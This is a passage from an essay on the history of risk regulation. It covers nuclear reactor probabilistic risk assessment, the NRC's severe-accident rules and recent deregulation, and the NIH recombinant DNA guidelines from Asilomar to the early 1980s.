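- **Event trees** run forwards. The analyst starts with a failure, such as a small pipe break, and asks of each safety system in turn whether it works. Every path through the branches is a possible accident.
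- **Fault trees** run backwards. The analyst starts with an unwanted result, such as no emergency water reaching the core, and works out which combinations of failed pumps, closed valves and human errors would produce it. Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1962 for American ballistic missiles.

The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event trees. For example, if a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling then fails once in 100 demands, that path to a core melt occurs once in 100,000 years. The team calculated the frequencies of thousands of paths and added up those that ended in a melted core.

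The total came to about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, some fifty times the figure that had reassured the commissioners. With 100 reactors running, the chance of a core melt was about one in 200 each year. Small leaks, human mistakes and common-cause failures contributed most to the total, while large pipe breaks and burst pressure vessels, which regulators and industry had been arguing about for a decade, contributed little.

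Rasmussen's team also concluded that most core melts would hurt nobody outside the plant. They estimated that an accident would promptly kill ten or more people once in three million reactor-years, or in about one melt in 150. They expected a thousand or more such deaths once in 100 million reactor-years, the same rate the AEC had assigned to Class 9 accidents by judgment. By the study's estimates, the AEC's guess was far too low for core melts in general but about right for the worst ones.

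### Doubts about the study

In its review, the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) called the draft a breakthrough and agreed that the risk was low. The staff thought core melts were substantially less frequent than the draft estimated. But they wrote that such a calculation is "only as good as human imagination has permitted", and they questioned whether the factors were independent and whether two plants, Surry 1 and Peach Bottom 2, could represent a hundred.

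The staff worried that the results might change if the study included either of two omitted events, the ejection of a control rod from a boiling water reactor or a severe earthquake. Rasmussen's team had put the chance of an earthquake stronger than a plant's design allowed for at between one in 10,000 and one in a million per year. They thought an earthquake at the design limit would disable enough equipment to melt the core between one time in ten and one time in a hundred. They then left earthquakes out as insignificant, although multiplying the upper ends of those two ranges gives one in 100,000 per year, about a sixth of the draft's total core-melt frequency. The staff said the team's treatment of earthquakes was too shallow to support leaving them out.

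The executive summary of the final report drew the most criticism. It compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risks from fires, plane crashes and meteorites, and rated a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people about as likely as a meteorite strike that did. The reactor figures came from an untried method, unlike those for plane crashes, which have a long record. The graphs also counted only deaths soon after the accident. The same summary gives an extra 170 fatal cancers a year for a one-in-a-million accident, or about 5,000 deaths over thirty years if that rate lasted.

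Rasmussen's team admitted they could not prove they had covered every accident sequence, but they considered a serious omission unlikely because their search had been systematic. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis found the method sound but the stated uncertainties too narrow. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979 and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

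### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, and water drained out for more than two hours. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held.

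This was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error. Rasmussen's team had given this kind of accident the most weight, while the design-basis method had given it very little. Wellock says the accident restored the reputation of the team's study, and he is right as far as the type of accident goes. The mild effect outside the plant also fits what the team had expected of most core melts.

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 suggests that Rasmussen's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was, if anything, too low. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, in which the estimate predicts 0.02 core melts, though a single event is weak evidence. The worldwide record also suggests that the estimate was too low. At least five power reactors have suffered large core melts in a little over 20,000 reactor-years, one at Three Mile Island, one at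 Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or five times the estimate. Rasmussen's team had allowed for an error of a factor of five in either direction, so this rate is at the edge of their range. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Chernobyl's design was very different from that of American reactors, and one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima.

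In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals for how much risk from reactors it would tolerate. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed a thousandth of the risk from all other accidents. A matching goal covers cancer. The *Reactor Safety Study* put the average American's chance of dying in an accident at one in 1,600 a year, so a thousandth of that is about one in 1.6 million a year.

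In everyday work, the NRC's staff use substitutes for the goals that are easier to calculate, typically core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years and a large early release no more than once in 100,000. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) sets out how both the goals and the substitutes were derived. The core-damage limit is twice the frequency that Rasmussen's team estimated for existing reactors. The goals are a policy statement that guides the NRC's decisions, so a plant's owner does not break the law by missing them.

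### Five rules on severe accidents

Between 1981 and 2019 the NRC wrote binding regulations on five kinds of accident that the original design basis had left out or underrated.

| Hazard and rule | Main duty | What had happened by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrogen: 10 CFR 50.44, as amended in 1981 and 1985 | Keep hydrogen from exploding in the more vulnerable containments | A hydrogen burn at Three Mile Island in 1979 |
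| Failure to shut down: 50.62 (1984) | Install separate equipment to shut the reactor down or limit the harm | Partial failures, without core damage |
| Station blackout: 50.63 (1988) | Cool the core for a set time without AC power | Grid failures and diesel failures, but no resulting core melt |
| Aircraft impact: 50.150 (2009) | Design new reactors to survive a large airliner | The attacks of 11 September 2001, on other buildings |
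| Beyond-design-basis events: 50.155 (2019) | Keep equipment and plans for extreme natural events, fires and explosions | Fukushima in 2011 |

Only the first and last rules followed a full event of the kind they addressed. At Three Mile Island, nearly half the fuel cladding reacted with steam, and the hydrogen this produced burned inside the containment about ten hours into the accident. The cooling rule of 1973–74 had required owners to keep hydrogen to 1 per cent of the possible total, but only in a calculated accident where emergency cooling worked. In 1981 the NRC made owners of boiling water reactors with small containments fill the containments with nitrogen so that hydrogen could not burn. In 1985 it made owners of certain other plants provide for the hydrogen that would be produced if 75 per cent of the cladding reacted.

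The ATWS rule followed shutdown failures at two American plants. In 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama failed to go in fully. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system failed at Salem 1 in New Jersey, and an operator had to shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators then found that the system had also failed three days earlier, unnoticed. Either of Salem's two breakers could have shut the reactor down, but both stuck because workers had maintained them badly in the same way, which was the kind of common-cause failure Epler had described.

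The NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.62 the following year, ending the dispute about the probability of a failed shutdown without deciding who was right. The rule required owners to install specific equipment rather than prove that such a failure was improbable. Pressurised water reactors had to have equipment, independent of the ordinary shutdown system, that would start auxiliary feedwater and trip the turbine. Boiling water reactors needed a second way to insert the rods, automatic tripping of the recirculation pumps, and a system to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons. In the earlier example, the rule reduces *c* by requiring a different kind of equipment, which adding more copies of the same relay could not do.

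The 1986 Chernobyl accident also involved the shutdown system. The reactor was already unstable when the operators pressed the emergency button, and the graphite tips on the control rods briefly increased the chain reaction before the rods could stop it. American reactors had no such rods, and the NRC changed little in response. The accident shows that a shutdown system can speed up the reaction it is meant to stop, a possibility that failure estimates such as 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹⁵ leave out.

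### Blackouts in the rule and at Fukushima

In a station blackout, a plant loses power from both the grid and its own emergency generators. It must cool the core with steam-driven pumps, batteries and other equipment that needs no AC power. The *Reactor Safety Study* had suggested that blackouts were an important source of risk, and the NRC issued a rule on them in 1988, before any blackout had melted a core.

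Under 10 CFR 50.63, each plant has to withstand a blackout for a specified time. The time depends on how many emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the plant is likely to lose the grid, and how long the grid will probably take to come back. The NRC's guidance allowed times between 2 and 16 hours, and the time for most plants was 4 or 8 hours.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami that followed flooded the generators and much of the switchgear. Units 1 and 2 had no grid power for about nine days, and units 3 and 4 were without it for longer. Nine days is 27 times the eight-hour requirement and more than 13 times the longest period in the guidance. The American rule was also based on the assumption that batteries would work, but several units lost theirs. The fuel in unit 1 began to melt within hours.

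The comparison is slightly unfair, because the American rule did not apply in Japan. Under the weaker Japanese guidance, designers did not have to consider a long blackout, on the assumption that the power lines or generators would soon be repaired. But the American method had the same underlying fault. It treated the loss of the grid and the failure of the generators largely as separate events and estimated how long each would last. At Fukushima, one earthquake both cut off the grid and caused the tsunami that flooded the generators. The AEC's staff had complained in 1974 about this combination of neglecting a natural hazard and assuming that failures were independent.

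After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators, and it put those duties into 10 CFR 50.155 in 2019. Owners must be able to keep the core and the spent fuel cool until outside help arrives and for as long as necessary after that, rather than for a fixed number of hours. The NRC treated these duties as necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum level of safety that the Atomic Energy Act requires regardless of cost. But the commissioners voted three to two to drop a staff proposal that would have required owners to protect the equipment against newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards.

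Other countries went further in requiring reactor designs to account for severe accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2012 design standard uses the term "design extension conditions" for accidents beyond the design basis that designers must still plan for. Designers can use realistic assumptions for these accidents, where a design-basis analysis would need pessimistic ones, but they must keep any release within acceptable limits, even after a core melt. They must also show that they have "practically eliminated" the few accidents that would be too severe to manage, such as one that bursts the containment early. An accident is practically eliminated if it is physically impossible or if designers can say with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

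The second half of that definition resembles the AEC's old "not credible", but the designer now has to justify the claim. The agency's standards do not bind states by themselves, but a 2014 European Union directive requires member states to make avoiding early and large radioactive releases an objective for new plants. The European EPR reactor has a core catcher, a device Westinghouse once proposed for Indian Point.

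### An expiry date for the aircraft rule

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14270, which required the NRC and other agencies to put expiry dates on many of their regulations. Most NRC rules fell outside the order because they belong to a licensing system that Congress had authorised. The NRC chose to include a few that it considered outdated, among them the aircraft rule, 10 CFR 50.150. That rule required applicants for new reactors to show that if a large airliner hit the plant, the core would stay cooled or the containment intact, with little action by operators.

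The NRC withdrew the plan's aircraft provision in January 2026 in response to six of the 15 comments on the plan, from three private citizens, two state agencies and an academic institute, but adopted the provision on 8 April. Under *The Sunset Rule* (NRC, 2026), the aircraft rule expires on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it. Each extension can last up to five years, and the agency must first ask the public about costs and benefits.

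Commenters feared that removing the rule would let safety fall below the legal minimum of adequate protection. The NRC answered that removal could not have that effect, because it had adopted the rule in 2009 as an improvement beyond that minimum. This is legally sound, but it does not address the objection that the improvement would be lost.

The NRC had also said that 10 CFR 50.155 addressed the same subject as the aircraft impact rule. Commenters replied that the aircraft impact rule governs how the building is designed, while 50.155 governs the response after a crash. The NRC conceded that the objectives were "slightly different", but it was right that 50.155 covers fires and explosions caused by an aircraft as well as natural disasters. It also agreed that, without the aircraft impact rule, owners could alter features designed for an aircraft impact under the ordinary plant-change procedure,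 which still requires a safety evaluation.

The NRC argues that higher costs weaken the case for the aircraft rule. In 2009 it expected few applications for new reactors, and the large designs then on offer had thick containments that already gave much of the protection. Many newer designs would not have such a containment, so protecting them would cost more. But the rule would also make the most difference for these reactors. The NRC replies that they are smaller and would release less radioactive material. This may be true, but it depends on the design, and the rule exists to make each applicant assess its own.

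In Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026), Jeremy Groom, then acting head of the NRC's reactor office, also cited better security at airports and on aircraft. The agency has promised a full cost-benefit analysis before it removes the rule. Normally an agency must justify repealing a safety rule, but because this one has an expiry date, it will disappear if the NRC does nothing, even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

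### Credible, realistic risks

Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. It calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds", where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks".

The first large change, under way since before the order, came in March 2026, when the NRC (2026) issued Part 53, its first new set of reactor licensing regulations since 1989. Part 53 is optional and covers any type of reactor. Developers who use it propose their own measures of overall risk and show that the plant meets them. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that risk assessment mostly supplements the older rules but is central to Part 53, where it helps determine which equipment counts as safety equipment and how the owner plans for emergencies. The final version also leaves out the aircraft requirement.

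Licensing based mainly on risk assessment suits designs with no large coolant pipe to break, but it relies most heavily on calculated accident frequencies for the reactors with the least operating history. The NRC acknowledges that developers of advanced reactors often lack extensive experimental data when they first apply for a licence.

That acknowledgement appears in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule released on 1 July 2026. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the 553-page proposal contains 17 separate measures. In the agency's announcement (NRC, 2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule would remove "unnecessary conservatism".

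The proposal would add general definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to the main reactor regulations for the first time. NRC reviewers now rely mainly on a list of accidents that their predecessors drew up for large water-cooled reactors. Under the new definitions, an applicant would sort accidents by how often the initiating event occurs and by some qualitative criteria. Design-basis events would still require pessimistic analysis and safety-grade equipment. Rarer events would face less stringent requirements, and events that are not credible could be excluded. The rules on ATWS, blackouts and hydrogen would stay because they apply to expressly named accidents.

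The NRC put the frequency thresholds in a draft guide, DG-1454, rather than in the regulation. An applicant could therefore argue for a different approach without an exemption, and the NRC could later change the thresholds without amending the regulation. If the thresholds are close to the cut-offs in the 2026 Idaho study of pipe breaks, the operating record is too short to confirm that an event falls below them. For rare events, "data-backed" therefore has to include support from models as well as data.

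The NRC chose to sort accidents by initiating event because an applicant can do this without a complete risk assessment. The method also fits the main finding of the *Reactor Safety Study*, that common small failures mattered more than rare large ones. It is weakest when experts underestimate the frequency of a natural hazard. If they estimate the frequency of a great flood to be just below the threshold, designers may no longer have to consider it, even though a flood can disable several safety systems at once.

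Under another proposed change, applicants would no longer have to analyse the ejection or dropping of a control rod, and could propose a different accident to test their control systems. This revives an argument from 1974, when the AEC's staff thought that rod ejection in a boiling water reactor was one of two omissions that might change the results of the *Reactor Safety Study*.

The NRC has also proposed separate rules for very small reactors, Part 57, which would revive the "maximum credible accident" of the 1950s. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, applicants would have to show that an accident would cause a dose of no more than 1 rem at the site boundary, compared with 25 rem under the 1962 siting rule. They could analyse either a worst hypothetical accident or a worst credible one, and could leave out physically unrealistic assumptions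 if they chose the credible one.

The same executive order told the NRC to consider a fixed limit below which radiation would count as safe. Whether such a limit exists was Weinberg's mouse problem, which no one had solved. In July 2026 the agency concluded that the evidence did not support one and kept the linear model, in which risk falls in proportion to dose (Mondaq, *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework*, 2026). It did propose to apply the model less strictly, including by raising dose thresholds for the public.

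Comments on the licensing proposal closed on 31 August 2026. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, lists the final rule for 26 February 2027, and Nieh has spoken of a commission review around the turn of the year. The new definitions are therefore unlikely to take effect before 2027. The timeline also lists "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions", a rule scheduled for 30 September 2026 that concerns the committee whose consultant first asked what would happen if the control rods stayed out.

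## Recombinant DNA research, 1974 to the early 1980s

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists in California learned to join genes from unrelated species. They used enzymes to cut DNA at particular sequences, joined the fragments in a test tube, and put the result into a living cell, which copied it along with its own DNA. The cell was usually *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12.

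Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to test whether *E. coli* K-12 would take up genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals and can make human cells malignant in culture. In 1971, microbiologists urged him to drop the experiment (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*), and he did so early the next year. Most researchers doing such work had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and knew little about handling germs.

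The microbiologists feared that a laboratory worker would accidentally swallow bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes. The bacteria would survive in the gut, or pass the genes to hardier *E. coli* already living there. Those bacteria would then spread from person to person, and the viral genes would enter human cells and cause cancer. In another version, the bacteria would carry the gene for botulinum toxin and make the toxin inside the people they colonised.

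No recombinant organism had harmed anyone. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines and reached millions of people in the mid-1950s. In *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, the biochemist Maxine Singer (1977) reported no sign that the virus had hurt them. This was a little reassuring, but only about 20 years had passed, and vaccination did not test what the virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

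### From a letter to the Guidelines

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other joined the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international conference.

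About 150 people, including 16 journalists and four lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated hazard and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. Neither the letter nor the conference's recommendations were legally binding.

NIH's new committee spent the rest of 1975 turning the Asilomar scheme into detailed rules. Most people who wrote in about a July draft thought it too lax, while others thought it too strict. In December the members voted item by item on three competing versions. Donald Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, calls this "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". As director of NIH, he then held a public hearing, which many of the scientists resented. He issued the Guidelines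 on 23 June 1976.

The committee had much less evidence than the AEC, which could at least heat pieces of cladding until they became brittle. It therefore set strict precautions and said NIH should change them only when substantial new information justified it. NIH was to review the Guidelines at least once a year.

### Physical and biological containment

The Guidelines combined two scales of containment. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment meant using bacteria and carrier DNA that would be unlikely to survive or spread if they escaped.

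| Level | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice by trained staff |
| P2 and P3 | Increasingly strict procedures and facilities, including safety cabinets and, at P3, air pressure below that of the surrounding building |
| P4 | An isolated, specially engineered facility for maximum containment |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, with carrier DNA unlikely to move to other bacteria |
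| EK2 | A genetically weakened system whose inserted DNA survives outside the laboratory at a rate of no more than one in 100 million, according to laboratory tests |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness tests in animals, including humans or other primates, have confirmed |

Singer expected a laboratory accident to release a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. At the EK2 limit, the chance that the inserted DNA would survive in at least one of 1,000 escaped bacteria was about one in 100,000. A millilitre of dense culture can contain a billion bacteria, and if that many spilled, the DNA might survive in ten of them.

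Each experiment needed a set level of both physical and biological containment, so that one barrier could make up for a failure in the other. This was defence in depth, and unlike the relays in the dispute over reactor shutdown, the two barriers were likely to fail for different reasons. Dropping a flask, for example, would breach the physical barrier but would not make the bacteria any better able to survive outside the laboratory.

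For some experiments, the committee thought the possible harm too great to rely on any containment. The 1976 text told researchers not to:

- use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or from cancer viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risks;
- deliberately clone genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum or diphtheria toxin;
- make plant pathogens likely to be more virulent or to infect more species;
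- release recombinant organisms into the environment;
- give microbes a drug resistance they were not known to acquire naturally, if this could undermine treatment of a disease;
- grow more than ten litres of culture containing recombinant DNA known to make a harmful product.

The committee could make exceptions only to the last of these.

### Primate DNA in *E. coli* K-12

One permitted experiment shows how the scales worked. Suppose a researcher in 1976 wanted to do a "shotgun" experiment, cutting up all the DNA from adult monkey tissue and putting the random fragments into K-12. The committee considered primate DNA the riskiest source, because its genes might function in humans and the tissue might contain unnoticed viruses. The researcher therefore needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2.

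By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so in practice the experiment had to use an EK2 system in one of the few P4 laboratories.

The requirements became less strict as the researcher learned more. DNA from embryonic tissue, which was less likely to contain viruses, needed only P3 with EK2. Work could continue at P2 with EK1 once the researcher had isolated a group of identical bacteria, rigorously characterised the DNA in it and had sufficient evidence that it contained no harmful genes. Biologists could therefore qualify for less strict rules by reducing the uncertainty, whereas a reactor's owner had to assume a pipe break however good the pipe was.

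### Researchers outside the funding condition

The National Institutes of Health (1976) applied the Guidelines to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors from the day it announced them. They were binding on those researchers and voluntary for everyone else. By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other federal agencies had said they would apply the same rules to their grantees. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), an agency could enforce the Guidelines against researchers who received federal money, even though no statute or regulation contained them.

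The legal basis for enforcing the Guidelines was uncertain even for grantees. Fredrickson stresses that the Guidelines were not regulations and that most of the verbs were "shoulds". *Federal Regulation of Recombinant DNA Technology* (Naumann, 1986) describes two theories: either NIH enforced a promise that each institution made when it took the money, or the Guidelines were administrative rules with some legal force of their own. In 1985 a federal appeals court treated NIH approval as an explicit condition of funding, which favours the first theory.

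NIH applied the sanction at least once. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without permission to try to treat patients in Israel and Italy for an inherited blood disorder. NIH found that he had broken both the Guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. He lost at least two of his four NIH grants, and for three years new ones were harder for him to get.

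NIH had no such leverage over a company that paid for its own research. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977) describes a patent application by two California researchers that would have made commercial users of the gene-splicing method comply with the Guidelines. The Patent Office also offered to speed up applications from inventors who complied, but it excused departures needed to protect trade secrets. It suspended most of the offer two months later, after criticism in Congress. Many companies followed the Guidelines voluntarily, and some sent their plans to NIH's committee for review. Naumann was uneasy about relying on voluntary compliance in an industry where safety took time and money.

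### Section 361 and a disease nobody had caught

In November 1976 two environmental groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, petitioned the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), NIH's parent department, to hold hearings and meanwhile impose the Guidelines on everybody. They relied on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the department make regulations to prevent communicable diseases from spreading between states or from abroad. The petitioners argued that an altered microbe able to survive and multiply outside the laboratory could cause such a disease, even though none had yet done so.

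A federal interagency committee chaired by Fredrickson was already examining the question. Its lawyers reviewed section 361 and the laws on workplace safety, toxic chemicals and the transport of hazardous materials. They concluded that no existing authority, alone or in combination, "would clearly reach all research and other uses" of the technique, as Fredrickson (1977) told a Senate subcommittee in *Summary Statement*. The full committee agreed and asked for a new statute.

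Section 361 was hard to use because of the range of research to be regulated, as well as the evidence required. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, HEW could use the section for comprehensive regulation only after reasonably concluding that the products of the research *may* cause human disease. This standard did not require an outbreak. HEW could probably have met it for a gut bacterium with a botulinum gene, but would have struggled to do so for much of the harmless-looking work that the Guidelines also covered.

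The other laws had similar gaps. The Occupational Safety and Health Act did not cover state universities, and it required employers to protect workers from "recognized hazards", which excluded purely conjectural ones. The Toxic Substances Control Act exempted chemicals made for scientific experiments, and its main provision allowed regulation only after a finding of unreasonable risk.

The government later moved closer to the petitioners' position on section 361, but HEW still did not use the section, and no court decided whether it could. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memorandum for a House subcommittee, Zimmerman (1978) reported that the administration had reviewed the idea again and that it "would work legally". Officials rejected it mainly because they thought it would set a bad precedent and might lead to the regulation of many other activities. Zimmerman had a stake in the legal question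 because he had signed the petition's covering letter as a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund.

### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Members of the 95th Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA. Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger introduced the first in February 1977. It would have made researchers liable for any injury they caused, even if they had not been careless. The interagency committee feared that universities would have to buy expensive insurance or stop the work. Congress had protected the nuclear industry from the same problem by capping its liability.

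The administration's bill, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced on 1 April, would have licensed laboratories, allowed inspections and imposed penalties. In an unlicensed laboratory, it would have treated as hazardous any DNA that was "not known not to pose a significant risk", so the laboratory could not have defended itself by pointing out that nobody had been hurt.

Hardly anyone in Congress disputed the safety standards, because every serious proposal relied on the NIH Guidelines. Zimmerman blames the bills' failure on a mass of procedural amendments and on scientists who misunderstood administrative law. Fredrickson gives more weight to the scientists' lobbying, and says that legislators lost their enthusiasm over the following year. Universities and environmental groups also fought over whether federal law should override stricter local rules, which the universities wanted.

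Zimmerman's memorandum described a simpler bill for early 1978. It would have applied the containment rules to everyone for two years, with a $5,000 civil fine for violations, and let HEW exempt work that posed no significant risk. A commission would have studied the longer-term questions. Fredrickson called the bill the most promising solution so far, but Congress did not pass it or any of the others.

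### Cambridge and Britain

The Cambridge City Council in Massachusetts held its first hearing on recombinant DNA on the day NIH issued the Guidelines. Harvard was planning a new laboratory for this research, and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime enemy of the university, warned of a creation that "slips beyond control". According to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the council voted the next month for a three-month moratorium and later extended it by three months. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that the scientists stopped voluntarily, so the pause may have depended more on their cooperation than on the council's legal power.

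The council gave the question to a board of seven residents, none of whom had done biological research. They included a clerk from a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. The board heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. In February 1977 the council made almost all of the board's recommendations law.

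The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* required specific safety training for laboratory workers and put representatives of the technicians on the committees that oversaw research. As law, it applied whether or not the research had a federal grant. Eight other cities and two states later passed their own laws. When biotechnology companies arrived in the 1980s, Cambridge set stricter rules for them than it had first set for universities. The rules don't seem to have driven companies away, since some 130 now hold permits for biological research there.

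Britain regulated genetic manipulation nationally through workplace safety law, the kind of law that American officials had found too narrow. The Health and Safety (Genetic Manipulation) Regulations 1978 took effect in August of that year. They required anyone who intended to carry out genetic manipulation to notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, and the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, whose members included scientists, employers and trade unionists. The duty applied to companies as well as universities, and failure to notify was an offence.

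The British rule formally required less than the American one. It imposed a duty to notify, and the advisory group recommended containment case by case. The 1976 report on which the group based its work did not ban any experiments. Fredrickson compares the American approach to a code and the British one to common law, which develops through decisions. The British system covered more people and was easier to adjust, but its requirements were less specific.

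### Evidence about K-12 and polyoma

Within six months of issuing the Guidelines, Fredrickson thought they needed revision. He regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted more specialists in infectious disease. In June 1977 NIH brought such specialists together in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K-12.

The Falmouth participants had evidence that K-12 does not normally settle in the human bowel and lacks several properties a gut pathogen needs to cause disease and spread. The meeting's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported their agreement that inserting pieces of DNA in the laboratory could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. This answered the simplest form of the original fear, but some participants objected that K-12 might still pass its new genes to a hardier strain before dying. Singer had put the rate of such transfer very low for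 the approved carrier DNA, but those figures came from laboratory conditions designed to resemble nature.

Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, ran a direct test with polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents but does not appear to infect people. Polyoma infects mice so readily that even a small escape of working viral DNA ought to show up. They and their colleagues put the complete viral DNA into weakened K-12, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, and looked for signs of infection. The 1976 rules required them to do this in a P4 laboratory.

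Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. In some experiments, recombinant DNA or bacterial viruses carrying it did infect mice when researchers injected them, but much less efficiently than polyoma itself. The results suggest that a tumour virus's DNA is far less dangerous in K-12 than in the virus. They are weaker evidence about other viruses, toxins, and cancers that might take decades to appear.

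Opponents of the research had sued in 1977 to stop this experiment, and a court refused an injunction in March 1978. The opponents' concern was understandable, because Rowe and Martin were deliberately making one of the organisms people feared, though they used a mouse virus and worked in a P4 laboratory.

### Relaxation by date

The 1976 text promised regular review but did not say how NIH should make changes. A second lawsuit tried to halt all recombinant research, and critics argued that NIH had broken environmental law by issuing the Guidelines before it had assessed their effects. The rules stayed almost frozen for two and a half years while the science moved on. NIH then relaxed them in steps:

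- **January 1979.** A complete revision took effect. NIH exempted many experiments it now considered harmless, reduced containment for others, and added a procedure for further changes. HEW also broadened the advisory committee's public membership.
- **January 1980.** NIH moved most K-12 experiments to P1 with EK1, the lowest level on both scales.
- **September 1980.** The advisory committee stopped reviewing the details of large-scale facilities and left this to the biosafety committees of individual institutions.
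- **By 1983.** Most work with K-12, and with certain yeast and soil bacteria, was exempt. Naumann attributes this to their long laboratory history, well-mapped genes and weakened state.

The monkey-DNA experiment that required a P4 laboratory in June 1976 required only P1 in January 1980 and was generally exempt a few years later. NIH still required case-by-case approval for some of the experiments it had originally banned, including the cloning of potent toxin genes and deliberate releases into the environment. The polyoma group published its main results in March 1979, after the first large revision had taken effect, so those results support the later relaxations better than the first.

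### Precaution or control of the agenda

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, defends the episode in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He argues that in 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the harm, and that scientists earned public trust by raising the alarm before anyone was hurt. The committee met in public, tightened or loosened its rules as it learned, and delayed the research by two or three years at most. Walters concedes that the Asilomar invitation list was narrow and that the lack of a revision procedure was a serious mistake.

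Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge board, and the historian Susan Wright wrote more critical histories of the controversy. Asilomar's organisers had defined the problem as laboratory accidents, which biologists could manage themselves, and had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. In their account, voluntary restraint helped scientists keep legislators from intervening, and the rules then loosened because of pressure from industry and foreign competition as well as new evidence.

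Some of the record supports the critics. Fredrickson hoped that Congress would not revive its bills. In 1980 and 1981, several of Asilomar's organisers backed proposals to make the remaining rules voluntary and abolish the advisory committee, but NIH refused. Walters notes that industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. They may have been responding to the same evidence, or to fear of losing business to one another.

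The evidence about K-12 was nevertheless real, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant research in 50 years. This record can't show how much the precautions helped, because nobody ran the early experiments without them on a comparable scale, but it does suggest that relaxing the rules for ordinary K-12 work was correct.

The critics have a stronger case about weapons. The National Institutes of Health (1976) gave "possible deliberate misuse" a heading in its draft environmental statement, but the Guidelines dealt with accidents. According to Peterson, fear of biological weapons was fading by the early 1970s because the superpowers were negotiating a ban. The Soviet Union signed that ban and then secretly used genetic engineering in a large weapons programme. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA as a student, told the Crimson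 that the fear had been overblown in one way and too small in another, since almost everyone had worried about accidental release.

Scientists, ethicists and others returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The agenda included biological weapons, AI and synthetic cells, and participants also discussed mirror organisms, which have no natural relatives to study. NIH still requires compliance with the Guidelines as a condition of funding. Since June 2025 it has also required institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees, and that year it began a wider effort to modernise the system.

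## Gain-of-function research and mirror organisms

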